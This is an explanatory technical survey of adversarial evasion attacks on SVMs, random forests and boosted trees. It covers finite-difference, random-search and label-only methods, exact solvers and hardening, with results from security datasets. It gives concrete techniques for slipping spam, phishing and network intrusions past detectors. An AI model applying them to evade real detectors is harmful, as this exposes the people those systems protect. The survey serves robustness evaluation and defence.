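Without the mimicry term, adding 5 to 10 keywords got almost every malicious file past the linear SVM. The gradient of a linear model is constant, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight until that keyword's count reached the cap of 100, then moved to the next. The radial SVM was harder to evade. With $\gamma = 1$, the mimicry term made the attack on it succeed significantly more often, which suggests that some earlier attempts failed because of the search. On the linear SVM, the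 term made the attack less effective because the attack already worked without it and the term used up changes.

These attacks used exact gradients, not finite differences. In the limited-knowledge version, the attacker computed the gradients on a substitute SVM trained on 100 files that the target had labeled. This attack succeeded only slightly less often than the one with full knowledge. Training the substitute on the files' true labels worked about as well, because the target classified nearly all of them correctly. Hiding the parameters therefore gave very little protection against an attacker who knew the features and had similar files.

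### The effect of kernel width

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, measured how often exact gradients fail on radial SVMs. They first trained two models, with $\gamma = 100$ and $\gamma = 10{,}000$, on a toy problem with two features. Both classified every test example correctly. Two inputs that reached the first model's boundary either drifted away from the second model's boundary or took far longer to reach it.

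They then attacked SVMs that distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, counting an attack as successful if the class changed within 30 steps. The table shows the results for 3s and 4s from MNIST. Its last column gives the share of support vectors for 3 that have a support vector for 4 within a distance of $2/\sqrt{\gamma}$, at which the similarity is $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018.

| $\gamma$ | Test accuracy | 3 changed to 4 | 4 changed to 3 | Opposing support vector in range |
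|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.035 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 98.1% | 96.7% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% | 61.7% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

Every attack succeeded against linear SVMs on the same digits. An owner could apparently make a radial SVM more robust by choosing a larger $\gamma$, since this barely changes its accuracy. Han and Rubinstein describe the drop in attack success as a phase transition. That fits the attack that turns 1s into 2s, where success fell from 90.1% at $\gamma = 0.1$ to 36.3% at 0.125, but the decline in the table above is more gradual.

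They propose using the last column to predict vulnerability without running an attack. This works well here, but less well on USPS, a set of digits from scanned envelopes. When the attack tried to turn 1s into 0s at $\gamma = 0.06$, 98.3% of the support vectors had an opposing one in range, yet only 8.0% of attacks succeeded. A low share seems to predict the failure of gradient descent more reliably than a high share predicts its success.

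The effect was also weaker on email. On Spambase, which describes each message by 57 features, the attack got 41.8% of spam classified as legitimate at $\gamma = 0.2$ and 13.3% at $\gamma = 100$.

Han and Rubinstein's alternative attack shows what was behind some of the failures. It is meant for classifiers with three or more classes, which compute one score per class. Plain gradient descent lowers the score of the current class, $g_1$, but the runner-up's score, $g_2$, may fall along with it, so that the order never changes. They minimize the quotient $g_1/g_2$ instead, whose gradient is

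$$\frac{g_2 \nabla g_1 - g_1 \nabla g_2}{g_2^2}$$

If the scores are 0.6 and 0.2, this puts three times as much weight on raising the second score as on lowering the first. On SVMs for all ten MNIST digits with $\gamma = 0.5$, the attack's success rate rose from about 24% to 100%. The pixel changes added up to 17.8 on average, against 19.3 when the same method attacked a linear SVM. The radial SVM's boundary was no further away than the linear one's. The radial SVM had looked about four times as robust because plain gradient descent had failed to find its boundary.

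The quotient works less well when the second-highest score is negative, because a step against the gradient then raises both scores. On USPS the second-highest score was always negative, and success rose only from 38.2% to 71.2%. The method can't be used with two classes, because one score is the negative of the other and the quotient is always −1. It therefore can't show how close the boundary was in the two-class experiments with 3s and 4s.

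An attacker using finite differences can also use the quotient if the service returns a score for every class. The usual loss for black-box attacks, the difference between two log-probabilities, is the logarithm of the quotient of the two probabilities, so its gradient has the same direction as the quotient's. Using probabilities, which are never negative, might avoid the trouble on USPS, but Han and Rubinstein's experiments used raw scores.

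### Distant boundary or lost signal

An attack on an SVM can fail because the boundary lies beyond the allowed change, or because the search missed a boundary within reach. Only a distant boundary protects the owner against a better attack. Han and Rubinstein's results include both kinds of failure. At $\gamma = 0.01$, every attempt to turn a 3 into a 4 succeeded when the only limit was the number of steps. When they also limited each pixel's change to 0.3 and the total to 39.2, success fell to 34.5%. The slopes were as informative as before, so most of these failures seem to have occurred because the boundary was too far away. At $\gamma = 0.5$ with ten classes, the success of the quotient method shows that the search had missed a boundary within reach.

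Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, show how a lost signal can mislead an evaluator. One of their detectors is a radial SVM that uses eight features to label power-grid records as attacks or natural events. They report macro-F1, which averages the two classes' scores on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Labelling every record an attack gives about 0.415 and guessing gives about 0.50, so a score far below 0.415 means the detector is systematically wrong. They attacked the SVM with exact gradients and limited the change to each feature to a multiple of its standard deviation.

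| Largest change, in standard deviations | Similarity to support vectors, relative to the start | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 76% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0% | 0.42 |

An attacker with a larger limit can make every change that a smaller limit allows, so the true worst case can only get worse down the table. The measured damage shrinks instead, because the attack's steps grow with the limit. At the larger limits, they move the inputs to where the kernel is nearly zero and the SVM gives every record the same label. An evaluator who tested only at 2 standard deviations would have missed most of the harm. Islam and Shihavuddin repeated the test with eight values of $\gamma$, and each time some smaller change lowered the detector's score to between 0.27 and 0.42 below the constant-label score. The detector was weak before the attack, so many records probably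 lay close to the boundary.

They also ran black-box attacks with about 600 queries per record. The Square attack, which uses the classifier's scores, made the SVM flag every natural event as an attack, but reduced the share of real attacks it detected by only four percentage points. HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, must start from an input that the classifier assigns to the other class. For 76% of the records, it found no such input among 100 random ones, and the software returned the record unchanged. For the rest, the median change needed was 0.013 standard deviations, and the SVM had labelled nearly all of these records natural.

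Both results are expected if the flat region far from the support vectors belongs to the "attack" class, as in the example with $b = 0.1$. False alarms are then easy to cause, while disguising an attack requires finding a small region classified as natural. That region was often within reach, because the score of 0.16 under the gradient attack is only possible if many real attacks passed as natural after changes of at most 0.1 standard deviations. The Square attack failed to find most of these changes, so an intruder trying to evade this detector with that number of queries was at a real disadvantage without the gradient.

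An owner can sometimes prove that an input is safe from attack. Ranzato and Zanella built a tool that computes an SVM's score for a whole range of inputs at once. In one of their examples, an SVM with a polynomial kernel classifies the point $(5, 1)$, and each feature may change by up to 1. Simple interval arithmetic puts the score between −9.2 and 12.7, which is too wide to rule out a change of class. A finer method, which tracks how different terms depend on the same feature, narrows the range to between 0.20 and 3.07. Because the score stays above zero, no attack within that limit can succeed. The tool also handles radial kernels. If it fails to find a proof for a curved boundary, the input may still be safe, because the computed range can be wider than the true one.

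Without a proof, evaluators must estimate the distance by attacking the model. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) approximates the smallest successful change for each input by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval in which it must lie. It finds that kernel models trained on adversarial examples were the most robust of those compared. If the attack loses its signal, the estimated distance will be too large, so the estimate is most convincing when several different attacks agree on it.

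## How can finite differences work on a random forest, which has no gradient?

A random forest's score is flat between jumps, so its gradient there is zero and doesn't show an attacker which way to move. A finite difference can, because it compares the scores at two separate inputs. If there is a jump between them, the scores usually differ, and the sign of the difference gives the direction. The difference step $h$ has to be long enough to reach a jump, and an attack with too short a step can make a vulnerable forest look safe.

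### A staircase with three steps

Suppose a forest has three trees, each with a single split on the same feature $x$. The first votes for class 1 when $x$ is above 0.42, the second when it is above 0.50 and the third when it is above 0.61. The score is the share of votes for class 1, so it rises from 0 to 1/3, 2/3 and 1 as $x$ passes the three thresholds. The forest chooses class 1 when at least two trees vote for it, so when $x$ is above 0.50. An attacker starts at $x = 0.40$, in class 0, and takes a central difference.

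| $h$ | Score at $0.40 - h$ | Score at $0.40 + h$ | Central difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1/3 | 3.3 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The shortest step gives no information. The other two steps give different values, but both are positive, which is enough for an attack that uses only the sign. With $h = 0.05$ and moves of 0.06, the attacker goes to 0.46, measures a difference of 6.7 there, and then moves to 0.52, where two trees vote for class 1.

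None of these numbers is close to the true slope at 0.40, which is zero. A central difference adds up the jumps between $x - h$ and $x + h$ and divides by $2h$. That makes it the exact slope of a different function, the moving average of the score:

$$\bar g_h(x) = \frac{1}{2h}\int_{x-h}^{x+h} g(t)\,dt, \qquad \bar g_h'(x) = \frac{g(x+h) - g(x-h)}{2h}$$

The second equation holds whenever neither end of the window falls exactly on a threshold. Averaging over the window turns the forest's piecewise constant output into a continuous function with slopes the attacker can follow. A shorter step brings the estimate closer to the true slope, as it does with an SVM, but a forest's true slope is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction.

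*Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) uses differences for this reason. Its substitute model combines several models, some of them tree-based, so the attack cannot differentiate it. The attack shifts the selected features along a random direction and compares the scores before and after. The paper calls the length of the shift the "smoothing parameter", which matches its role in the formula above. The direction has length 1, so with 48 features a shift of $h$ moves a typical feature by about $h/7$. The attacker has to allow for that when choosing $h$.

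### Choosing a step without seeing the thresholds

On a forest, the best step depends on the distance to the nearest threshold that affects the score. Suppose an attacker used the step of 0.0001 that Chen and colleagues used for ZOO on a forest trained on images. Pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 are multiples of 1/255. If the training program puts each threshold midway between two observed values, the nearest threshold is at least 1/510, or about 0.002, from any pixel's value. That is 20 times ZOO's step, so every slope measured on an unaltered image would be exactly zero.

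Software libraries may use a much longer step. The documentation for Holistic AI's Python library gives a default of 0.2 for *holisticai.robustness.attackers.ZooAttack*. Two evaluators who both report results for "ZOO" may therefore have used steps that differ by a factor of 2,000. They might still get similar results on a neural network, but on a forest one attack could work and the other fail completely.

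A step can also be too long. Suppose a deeper tree votes for class 1 only when $x$ is between 0.42 and 0.60. At $x = 0.40$, a central difference with $h = 0.05$ gives a slope of 10. With $h = 0.25$, it gives zero, because the tree votes for class 0 at both 0.15 and 0.65. A forward difference can also miss a nearby jump because it covers only one side of the point. At $x = 0.45$ in the three-tree forest, a forward difference with $h = 0.04$ is zero, while a central difference with the same $h$ picks up the jump at 0.42.

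An attacker can deal with much of this by trying several lengths, which takes two queries per feature for each length. After finding two inputs with different scores, the attacker can locate a jump between them by repeatedly halving the interval. Eight queries narrow an interval of 0.25 to less than 0.001, which helps keep the final perturbation small.

### Why more trees help the attacker

Because the trees in a forest learn from different examples, they place their thresholds for a given feature at slightly different values. With more trees, the forest's output has more and smaller jumps, and begins to resemble a slope. If $K$ thresholds fall at random between 0 and 1, the chance that none is within $h$ of an input is about $(1 - 2h)^K$. For $h = 0.01$, this is 94% with three thresholds, 13% with 100, and practically zero with 1,000.

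Finite differences work less well on real forests than this calculation suggests. The thresholds are spread over all the features, and a threshold deep in a tree matters only if the input reaches that branch. A feature with two values, such as whether a web address contains an @ sign, may have the same threshold in every tree, so adding trees doesn't make the jump easier to reach. The owner can also hide smaller jumps more easily by rounding. In a forest of 1,000 voting trees, a single changed vote moves the score by 0.001, which usually disappears when the service rounds to two decimals.

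### Reading the differences from the trees

An attacker who has the trees doesn't need to guess $h$, because the thresholds are visible. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) gives two methods for this case, one fast and one exact. Both need the complete model, so the results show how small a change can fool a forest or boosted trees, but not how easily an outsider could find that change with queries.

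The fast method is greedy. In each round it considers every possible change to a single feature, makes the one that moves the score furthest towards the other class, and stops when the class changes. The obvious implementation, which runs every candidate change through every tree, is slow. A forest of 1,000 full trees of depth 4 has 15,000 thresholds, and each gives a candidate change. At four comparisons per tree, testing them all takes 60 million comparisons per round.

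Kantchelian and colleagues avoid most of this work with symbolic prediction, which goes through each tree once and keeps track of what would have to change for the input to reach each leaf. Take a message with 4 links and 2 known names per hundred words, and a tree with these leaves:

| Links | Known names | Leaf value | Features that must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 5 or fewer | −1 | links |
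| 3 or fewer | more than 5 | −2 | both |
| more than 3 | 1 or fewer | 2 | names |
| more than 3 | more than 1 | 0.5 | none |

The message is currently in the last leaf. The method records that reducing links to 3 lowers this tree's output by 1.5 and that reducing known names to 1 raises it by 1.5. It skips the second leaf because reaching it would require changing two features. Adding up these records across all the trees gives the effect of every single-feature change on the total score. The 1,000 trees have 31,000 nodes, and the method visits each at most once.

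Kantchelian and colleagues describe this as a fast way to compute finite differences. In effect, it tries every useful step length for every feature at once. An outsider, who doesn't know where the thresholds are, would need at least one query for each interval between them.

The greedy method is designed to change few features but can miss the smallest change. The exact method finds the smallest change by translating the trees into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For the three-tree forest, the program has a yes-or-no variable for whether $x$ is above each threshold. Its constraints keep these variables consistent, so that an input above 0.61 is also above 0.50, and require at least two votes for class 1. A general-purpose solver then minimizes the distance from 0.40 and returns a point just past 0.50. The same approach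 works when distance is measured by $L_0$, $L_1$, $L_2$ or $L_\infty$.

The exact method can't be fast on every set of trees unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Kantchelian and colleagues prove this by turning a logic puzzle into trees. Each of the puzzle's $m$ conditions becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the condition is met and $-m$ if it is not. The total is $m$ when every condition is met and at most −1 otherwise, so any input with a positive score solves the puzzle. Ordinary trained models are not designed to be hard to solve, and the solver handled the ones Kantchelian and colleagues tested in acceptable time.

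*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* describes another white-box shortcut. The attack represents an input by the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree, and searches greedily for a list that gives the wrong class and is closer to the original input.

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, used the exact program to measure the change needed to fool forests of 5 to 125 trees, with depths from 3 to 9. On three larger or more complex data sets, deeper trees tended to need smaller changes, but the number of trees had little or no effect once there were enough. Adding trees therefore seems to make the boundary easier to find with finite differences without bringing it much closer to the input.

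### Trees compared with other models

Kantchelian and colleagues also compared trees with other models on telling handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST. They took 100 test images that every model classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would fool each model.

| Model | Test error | Search for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (1,000, depth 4) | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest (80 trees) | 0.20% | exact |
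| Logistic regression, two versions | 1.5% | exact |
| Two groups of 30 linear classifiers | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network, three hidden layers | 0.25% | approximate |
| SVM with a radial kernel, $\gamma = 0.04$ | 0.25% | approximate |

The boosted trees and the forest were the easiest to fool as measured by all four distances, and changes that were tiny in $L_1$ or $L_2$ distance were enough. High accuracy on ordinary images is evidently a poor guide to robustness. One likely reason the trees are weak is that the result of a split doesn't depend on how far an input is past the threshold. Moving a pixel by 0.001 can have as much effect as moving it by 0.5, so an attacker can flip many votes with many very small changes.

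The radial SVM was apparently the hardest to fool, but some of its lead over the trees may come from a weaker search. For the trees, the solver found the smallest change that would fool them, but the approximate search used for the SVM and the neural network may have returned a larger change than necessary. Han and Rubinstein's results suggest that this matters, because gradient descent often failed to turn 3s into 4s at similar values of $\gamma$. The digits and stopping rules differ, so these results don't overturn the ranking.

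### Random search instead of slopes

Since measuring slopes is so delicate on trees, an attacker may do better with a random search such as Square Attack. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it for images. Under an $L_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$, it works as follows:

1. Start by adding vertical stripes to the image, one pixel wide, each changing a colour value by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random.
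2. Choose a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, randomly set the change inside it to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$.
3. Submit the result. Keep the new square if the loss is lower than the best so far, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat until the class changes or the queries run out, making the squares smaller on a fixed schedule.

Each trial uses one query, and the attack never divides by a small $h$. It moves every altered pixel straight to the edge of the allowed range, or to black or white if it reaches that first. These large steps suit a random forest, whose output changes only when an input crosses a threshold. With a limit of 0.25, an input at 0.40 in the three-tree forest moves to either 0.15 or 0.65, and the move to 0.65 crosses all three thresholds.

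In a table of data, neighbouring columns need not be related, so a "square" is a group of features that the attack changes together. Changing several features at once can reveal jumps that single-feature differences miss. Suppose a tree votes for class 1 only when two features are both above 0.50, and the input has 0.45 for each. Raising only one of them by 0.1 doesn't change the vote, so both finite differences are zero, but raising both by 0.1 does.

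Square Attack can also miss adversarial inputs. It moves to the edges of the range, so in the earlier example it would skip the class 1 region between 0.42 and 0.60. And it makes no progress if none of its trials lowers the loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a related form of random search converges, but the proof assumes a smooth function, so it does not cover trees.

### Three attacks on four security data sets

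*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) is the most direct test of finite differences on trees. Rajhans and Khawarey trained random forests and XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, on four data sets. One has 48 features describing web addresses used for phishing. The other three describe network traffic: UNSW-NB15 (43 features), NF-ToN-IoT (10 features) and HIKARI-2021 (83 features), which covers encrypted connections.

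They attacked each model with ZOO, Square Attack and HopSkipJump, which uses only the chosen class. Their version of ZOO takes forward differences and moves each feature according to the sign of its estimated slope. They scaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and allowed changes of up to 0.3. Their robustness index is the model's average accuracy as the limit grows from 0 to 0.3:

$$RI = \frac{1}{0.3}\int_0^{0.3} \text{accuracy}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

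An attack that achieves nothing leaves the index equal to the model's ordinary accuracy.

| Data | Model | Ordinary accuracy | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 | forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
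| NF-ToN-IoT | forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 | forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

On the phishing data, ZOO lowered XGBoost's index by 0.001, while Square Attack cut it to 0.362. An owner who tested only with ZOO would have thought the model almost perfectly robust. The forest's results fell between the two. Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the experiment with five random seeds, and the gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost persisted. It averaged between 0.53 and 0.58 on each data set.

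Finite differences worked on the forests, though less well than random search. They lowered the index by 0.06 on phishing, 0.16 on UNSW-NB15 and more than 0.3 on the other two datasets. ZOO did slightly more damage than HopSkipJump on the UNSW-NB15 forest, but the comparison is approximate because Rajhans and Khawarey tested HopSkipJump on 120 inputs and the other attacks on 300.

ZOO was also allowed more queries than Square Attack, so its poor results can't be due to having fewer. For each input and limit, ZOO could use $20(d + 1)$ queries, where $d$ is the number of features. This gave it 980 queries on phishing and 220 on NF-ToN-IoT, while Square Attack always had 150.

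Rajhans and Khawarey suggest that averaging makes a forest smoother than boosted trees, which is plausible. Tree depth may also matter. On the first two data sets, both models used 200 trees, with a maximum depth of 12 for the forests and 6 for XGBoost. A full tree of depth 12 has 4,095 splits and one of depth 6 has 63, so the forests could have had far more thresholds for a finite difference to cross. Separating the two explanations would require comparing forests and boosted trees of equal depth.

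They also suggest that ZOO works better on forests with fewer features, citing an index of 0.949 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.679 on NF-ToN-IoT. But their main table gives 0.806 for UNSW-NB15, and a later table gives 0.809 for the same forest, so the lower figure is probably right. The forest most vulnerable to ZOO, on HIKARI-2021, also had the most features, so the number of features doesn't seem to explain the differences.

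### More queries with the same step

To find out whether ZOO had failed for lack of queries, Rajhans and Khawarey varied the share of features it measured and the number of iterations. The changes in the index on the phishing data were:

| What they increased | XGBoost | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Features measured, from 12% to 100% | 0.970 to 0.970 | 0.957 to 0.926 |
| Iterations, from 20 to 200 | 0.920 to 0.920 | 0.843 to 0.820 |

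On the phishing data, more effort helped slightly against the forest and not at all against XGBoost. On UNSW-NB15, measuring all the features reduced XGBoost's index from 0.964 to 0.852, but more iterations did not consistently help. Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that the failure on phishing is intrinsic to XGBoost's flat regions.

The experiment doesn't establish this, because it used only one difference step, whose value the paper does not give. An attacker at 0.40 in the three-tree forest who measures with $h = 0.01$ gets zero, even after 200 repetitions. A single measurement with $h = 0.05$ gives a nonzero difference. The ablations show that extra queries don't make ZOO succeed at the step used, but a larger step might have.

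Another result suggests that the measured differences were not all zero. Rajhans and Khawarey also tracked SHAP values, which explain a prediction by dividing it among the features. ZOO's changes shifted these values substantially for XGBoost, even when the class stayed the same. If every difference had been zero, an attack that follows their signs would have left the inputs, and therefore the SHAP values, unchanged. So either some differences captured jumps in the model's output, or the software moved features at random when it measured zero.

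The position of the thresholds may be part of the answer. The paper describes the phishing features as having two or three values. A feature with values 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a threshold midway between them is at least one standard deviation from either value, well beyond the limit of 0.3. Square Attack still succeeded, so some features must take more values than the description suggests, or XGBoost must have placed some thresholds very close to the observed values. In the second case, a tiny change in one direction would cross the threshold, while a forward difference in the other direction would be zero. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that the position of the threshold for a two-valued feature depends on the software.

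### Training trees to resist attack

A classifier's owner can make its trees more robust, but perhaps only against one kind of change. Kantchelian and colleagues tried adversarial boosting on their images of 2s and 6s. Before adding each tree, they used the greedy method to change up to 28 pixels in every training image, then added the altered images, correctly labeled, to the training set. This produced more than 11 million altered images over 1,000 rounds. They also had to raise the maximum tree depth from 4 to 6 to keep the error acceptable.

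The hardened model's test error was 0.20%, slightly lower than before. It was even harder to fool than the radial SVM when measured by $L_0$, the number of changed pixels, but considerably easier to fool than the original boosted trees when measured by $L_1$, $L_2$ or $L_\infty$. Training against changes to a few pixels had made it more sensitive to small changes spread over many. The exact solver was still running on the hardened model after a day, so the model's $L_0$ result is only the smallest change found in an hour.

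Later methods build the attack into training more directly. Some change how each tree chooses its splits, by assuming an attacker could push examples near a threshold to the other side. Others change how boosting adds trees. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein do this for stumps, which are trees with one split. Each stump depends on a single feature, so when the attacker has a separate limit for each feature, the owner can find the worst change to each feature separately and add up the effects. For $T$ stumps, this takes time proportional to $T \log T$, which is fast enough to repeat during training.

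Gerlach and colleagues compared several such methods. Their adversarial accuracy counts only the test inputs for which the exact program finds no change within the limit that causes an error. The results below are for a set of card payments, some fraudulent, with a limit of about 0.00015 per feature.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.3 s |
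| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.76 | 0.03 | 2.2 s |
| Forest with robust splits (Groot) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 2.5 s |
| Robustly boosted stumps | 0.78 | 0.78 | 2,823 s |

The ordinary forest's collapse is larger than expected, since Gerlach and colleagues chose the limit so that about 10% of attacks on a tuned forest would succeed. On a set of census records, an ordinary forest's accuracy fell only from 0.85 to 0.84, so hardening could improve almost nothing. Gerlach and colleagues also warn that a model can gain robustness simply by assigning most inputs to the majority class. Adversarial accuracy is therefore more informative alongside the error rate for each class.

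To harden their models, Rajhans and Khawarey added inputs altered by Square Attack to the training data, a quarter as many as the original training set contained. XGBoost's index under Square Attack on phishing rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while its ordinary accuracy fell by 0.001. The UNSW-NB15 forest's index rose from 0.184 to 0.340, but its accuracy at the largest limit was still only 0.07. The phishing forest's index fell from 0.769 to 0.720, perhaps because the altered examples were too extreme for a model that was already fairly robust.

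After hardening, XGBoost's index under Square Attack on phishing doubled, but its index under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928. An owner who tested only with ZOO would have concluded that hardening had made the model worse. A plausible explanation is that retraining moved thresholds to where finite differences could detect them, so ZOO became more effective even though the model had become more robust.

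### What a failed attack shows

When a finite-difference attack on a forest succeeds, the adversarial example is real even if the slope estimates were crude. A failed attack is only weak evidence that the forest is robust, because the step may have been too short to reach a threshold, it may have jumped over a narrow region, or the attack may have needed to change two features together. The forest's owner can test the first two possibilities by varying $h$ and the third with random search. The owner also has the trees, and so can run an exact method instead of relying on failed attacks.

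Sometimes the exact method confirms that the trees are robust. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested a forest and XGBoost on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a collection of normal and malicious network traffic, and restricted which changes the attacker could make. Under SimBA, a black-box attack that queries the model directly, the forest still detected 99.8% of malicious traffic at the larger limit of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and XGBoost detected 99.3%. A search designed for trees did little better. The exact analysis then proved that no permitted change could reduce detection below 98.8% for the forest or 99.3% for XGBoost, so the attacks had failed because there were almost no successful evasions to find.

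## Does it help to return only the label?

Returning only the label stops the plain finite-difference attack, because a small change to the input almost never changes the class. But an attacker can still use the labels to measure how far away the decision boundary is in a given direction. That distance usually changes a little when the direction changes a little, so finite differences work on it. This attack needs more queries and often produces a larger perturbation than an attack that uses the scores or the model itself.

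### Why the plain method fails

The spam message with 4 links and 2 known names per hundred words has a score of 3. Adding 0.1 links per hundred words raises the score to 3.2, so an attacker who sees scores measures a slope of 2. An attacker who sees only labels gets "spam" both times and measures a slope of zero.

A label changes only at the decision boundary, so the difference step must be long enough to cross it. In the forest with thresholds at 0.42, 0.50 and 0.61, an attacker at 0.40 who sees the vote shares can use any step longer than 0.02. An attacker who sees only labels needs a step longer than 0.10, because only the threshold at 0.50 changes the class.

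Longer steps may not help when there are many features. Plain finite differences change one feature at a time, and even a large change to a single pixel rarely changes an image's label. Every difference is then zero, and the attacker can't tell which pixels to change.

### Measuring distance instead of score

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, replaced the score with a number that an attacker can work out from labels. For an original input $x_0$ and a direction $\theta$, let

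$$D(\theta) = \min\{\lambda > 0 : f(x_0 + \lambda\,\theta/\lVert\theta\rVert) \neq f(x_0)\}$$

This is the distance from $x_0$ to the first change of class in that direction. The smallest adversarial perturbation lies in the direction with the smallest $D$, so the attacker searches for that direction:

1. Choose a starting direction, for example towards an input that the classifier assigns to another class.
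2. Submit inputs at regular intervals along it until the label changes, then repeatedly halve the interval that contains the change.
3. Tilt the direction by a small random amount and measure the distance again. The boundary is usually close to where it was, so start from the old distance and move in or out by 1% at a time until the label changes, then halve the interval as before.
4. Divide the change in distance by the size of the tilt. This gives a forward difference of $D$ along the random direction. Average the estimates from several tilts (Cheng and colleagues used 20).
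5. Turn the direction towards shorter distances and go back to step 3.

For the spam message, suppose the attacker starts by only removing links (the direction $(-1, 0)$). Removing one link per hundred words leaves the message classified as spam, and removing two gets it past the filter. Halving that interval ten times locates the boundary at 1.5, to within 0.001. For simplicity, the attacker then changes one component of the direction at a time by 0.1, instead of using random tilts.

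| Direction (links, names) | Distance to the boundary | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 1.500 | |
| (−0.9, 0) | 1.500 | 0 |
| (−1, 0.1) | 1.436 | −0.64 |

The second row has a slope of zero because $(-0.9, 0)$ points the same way as $(-1, 0)$. In the third row, adding known names shortens the distance. Moving by 0.5 times the slope gives the direction $(-1, 0.32)$, where the distance is 1.358. The shortest possible distance is 1.342, in the direction $(-1, 0.5)$, so a single update closes most of the gap without the attacker seeing a score.

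An attacker who measures distances also controls their precision, because each extra query halves the interval. When a service returns scores, the service sets the number of decimals. If each measured distance is up to 0.001 too long, a tilt of 0.1 gives a slope that is off by at most 0.01. With a tilt of 0.005, the error could be 0.2, and bringing it back to 0.01 would take five more queries per distance. As a rough guide, a score with three decimals can take about a thousand values, and distinguishing that many takes ten labels, so withholding scores may multiply the number of queries per measurement by about ten.

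### Results on networks and boosted trees

Cheng and colleagues first attacked neural networks, using 100 images from each of three data sets. Every attack succeeded eventually, so they compared perturbation sizes. With about 126,000 queries per image on MNIST, the average $L_2$ perturbation was 2% larger than a strong white-box attack's. On CIFAR-10 it was 43% larger after 134,000 queries, and on ImageNet 61% larger after 237,000. The best earlier label-only method was a random walk that starts from a misclassified image and keeps any step that brings it closer to the original without restoring the correct class. On MNIST, the random walk took 143,000 queries to reach a perturbation of 1.11, while the new attack reached 1.05 after 52,000.

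They then attacked boosted trees trained on HIGGS, a set of simulated particle collisions, and on MNIST:

| Data | Queries | Average $L_2$ perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 4,229 | 0.346 |
| HIGGS | 11,139 | 0.218 |
| HIGGS | 29,598 | 0.170 |
| MNIST | 5,125 | 0.611 |
| MNIST | 11,858 | 0.558 |
| MNIST | 32,230 | 0.551 |

Cheng and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration that boosted trees are vulnerable. But Kantchelian and colleagues had published white-box attacks two years earlier, so the new part was attacking with labels alone. Seven times as many queries halved the perturbation on HIGGS, while six times as many reduced it by only 10% on MNIST. The small reduction on MNIST could mean that the attack had nearly found the smallest perturbation that changes the label, or that it was stuck at a larger one.

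### Trees break the smoothness assumption

The convergence proof for this attack assumes that the gradient of $D$ changes gradually as the direction turns. The number of iterations needed to reduce the average squared slope to $\delta^2$ is then at most proportional to $d/\delta^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. If $D$ has kinks but never changes faster than some fixed rate, the bound is weaker, proportional to $d^2/\delta^3$.

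Trees can violate both assumptions. Their boundaries consist of flat pieces that meet at corners, and $D$ has a kink wherever the direction passes a corner. $D$ can also jump. Suppose a tree assigns class 1 when $x_1$ is above 0.4 and $x_2$ is at most 0.2, or when $x_1$ is above 1. From the point $(0, 0)$, a direction slightly shallower than $(1, 0.5)$ reaches class 1 after a distance of about 0.45, but a slightly steeper one passes above the first region and reaches class 1 only after about 1.12. Cheng and colleagues say that $D$ is "usually continuous" and illustrate this with a boosted-tree classifier, but $D$ is not continuous for trees in general.

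Still, the attack has an advantage over score differences on trees, because a forest's score can be constant around an input while the distance to the boundary changes with direction. If the nearest piece of boundary is at $x_1 = 0.5$, turning towards it shortens the distance, and the attacker can measure this without knowing where any threshold lies.

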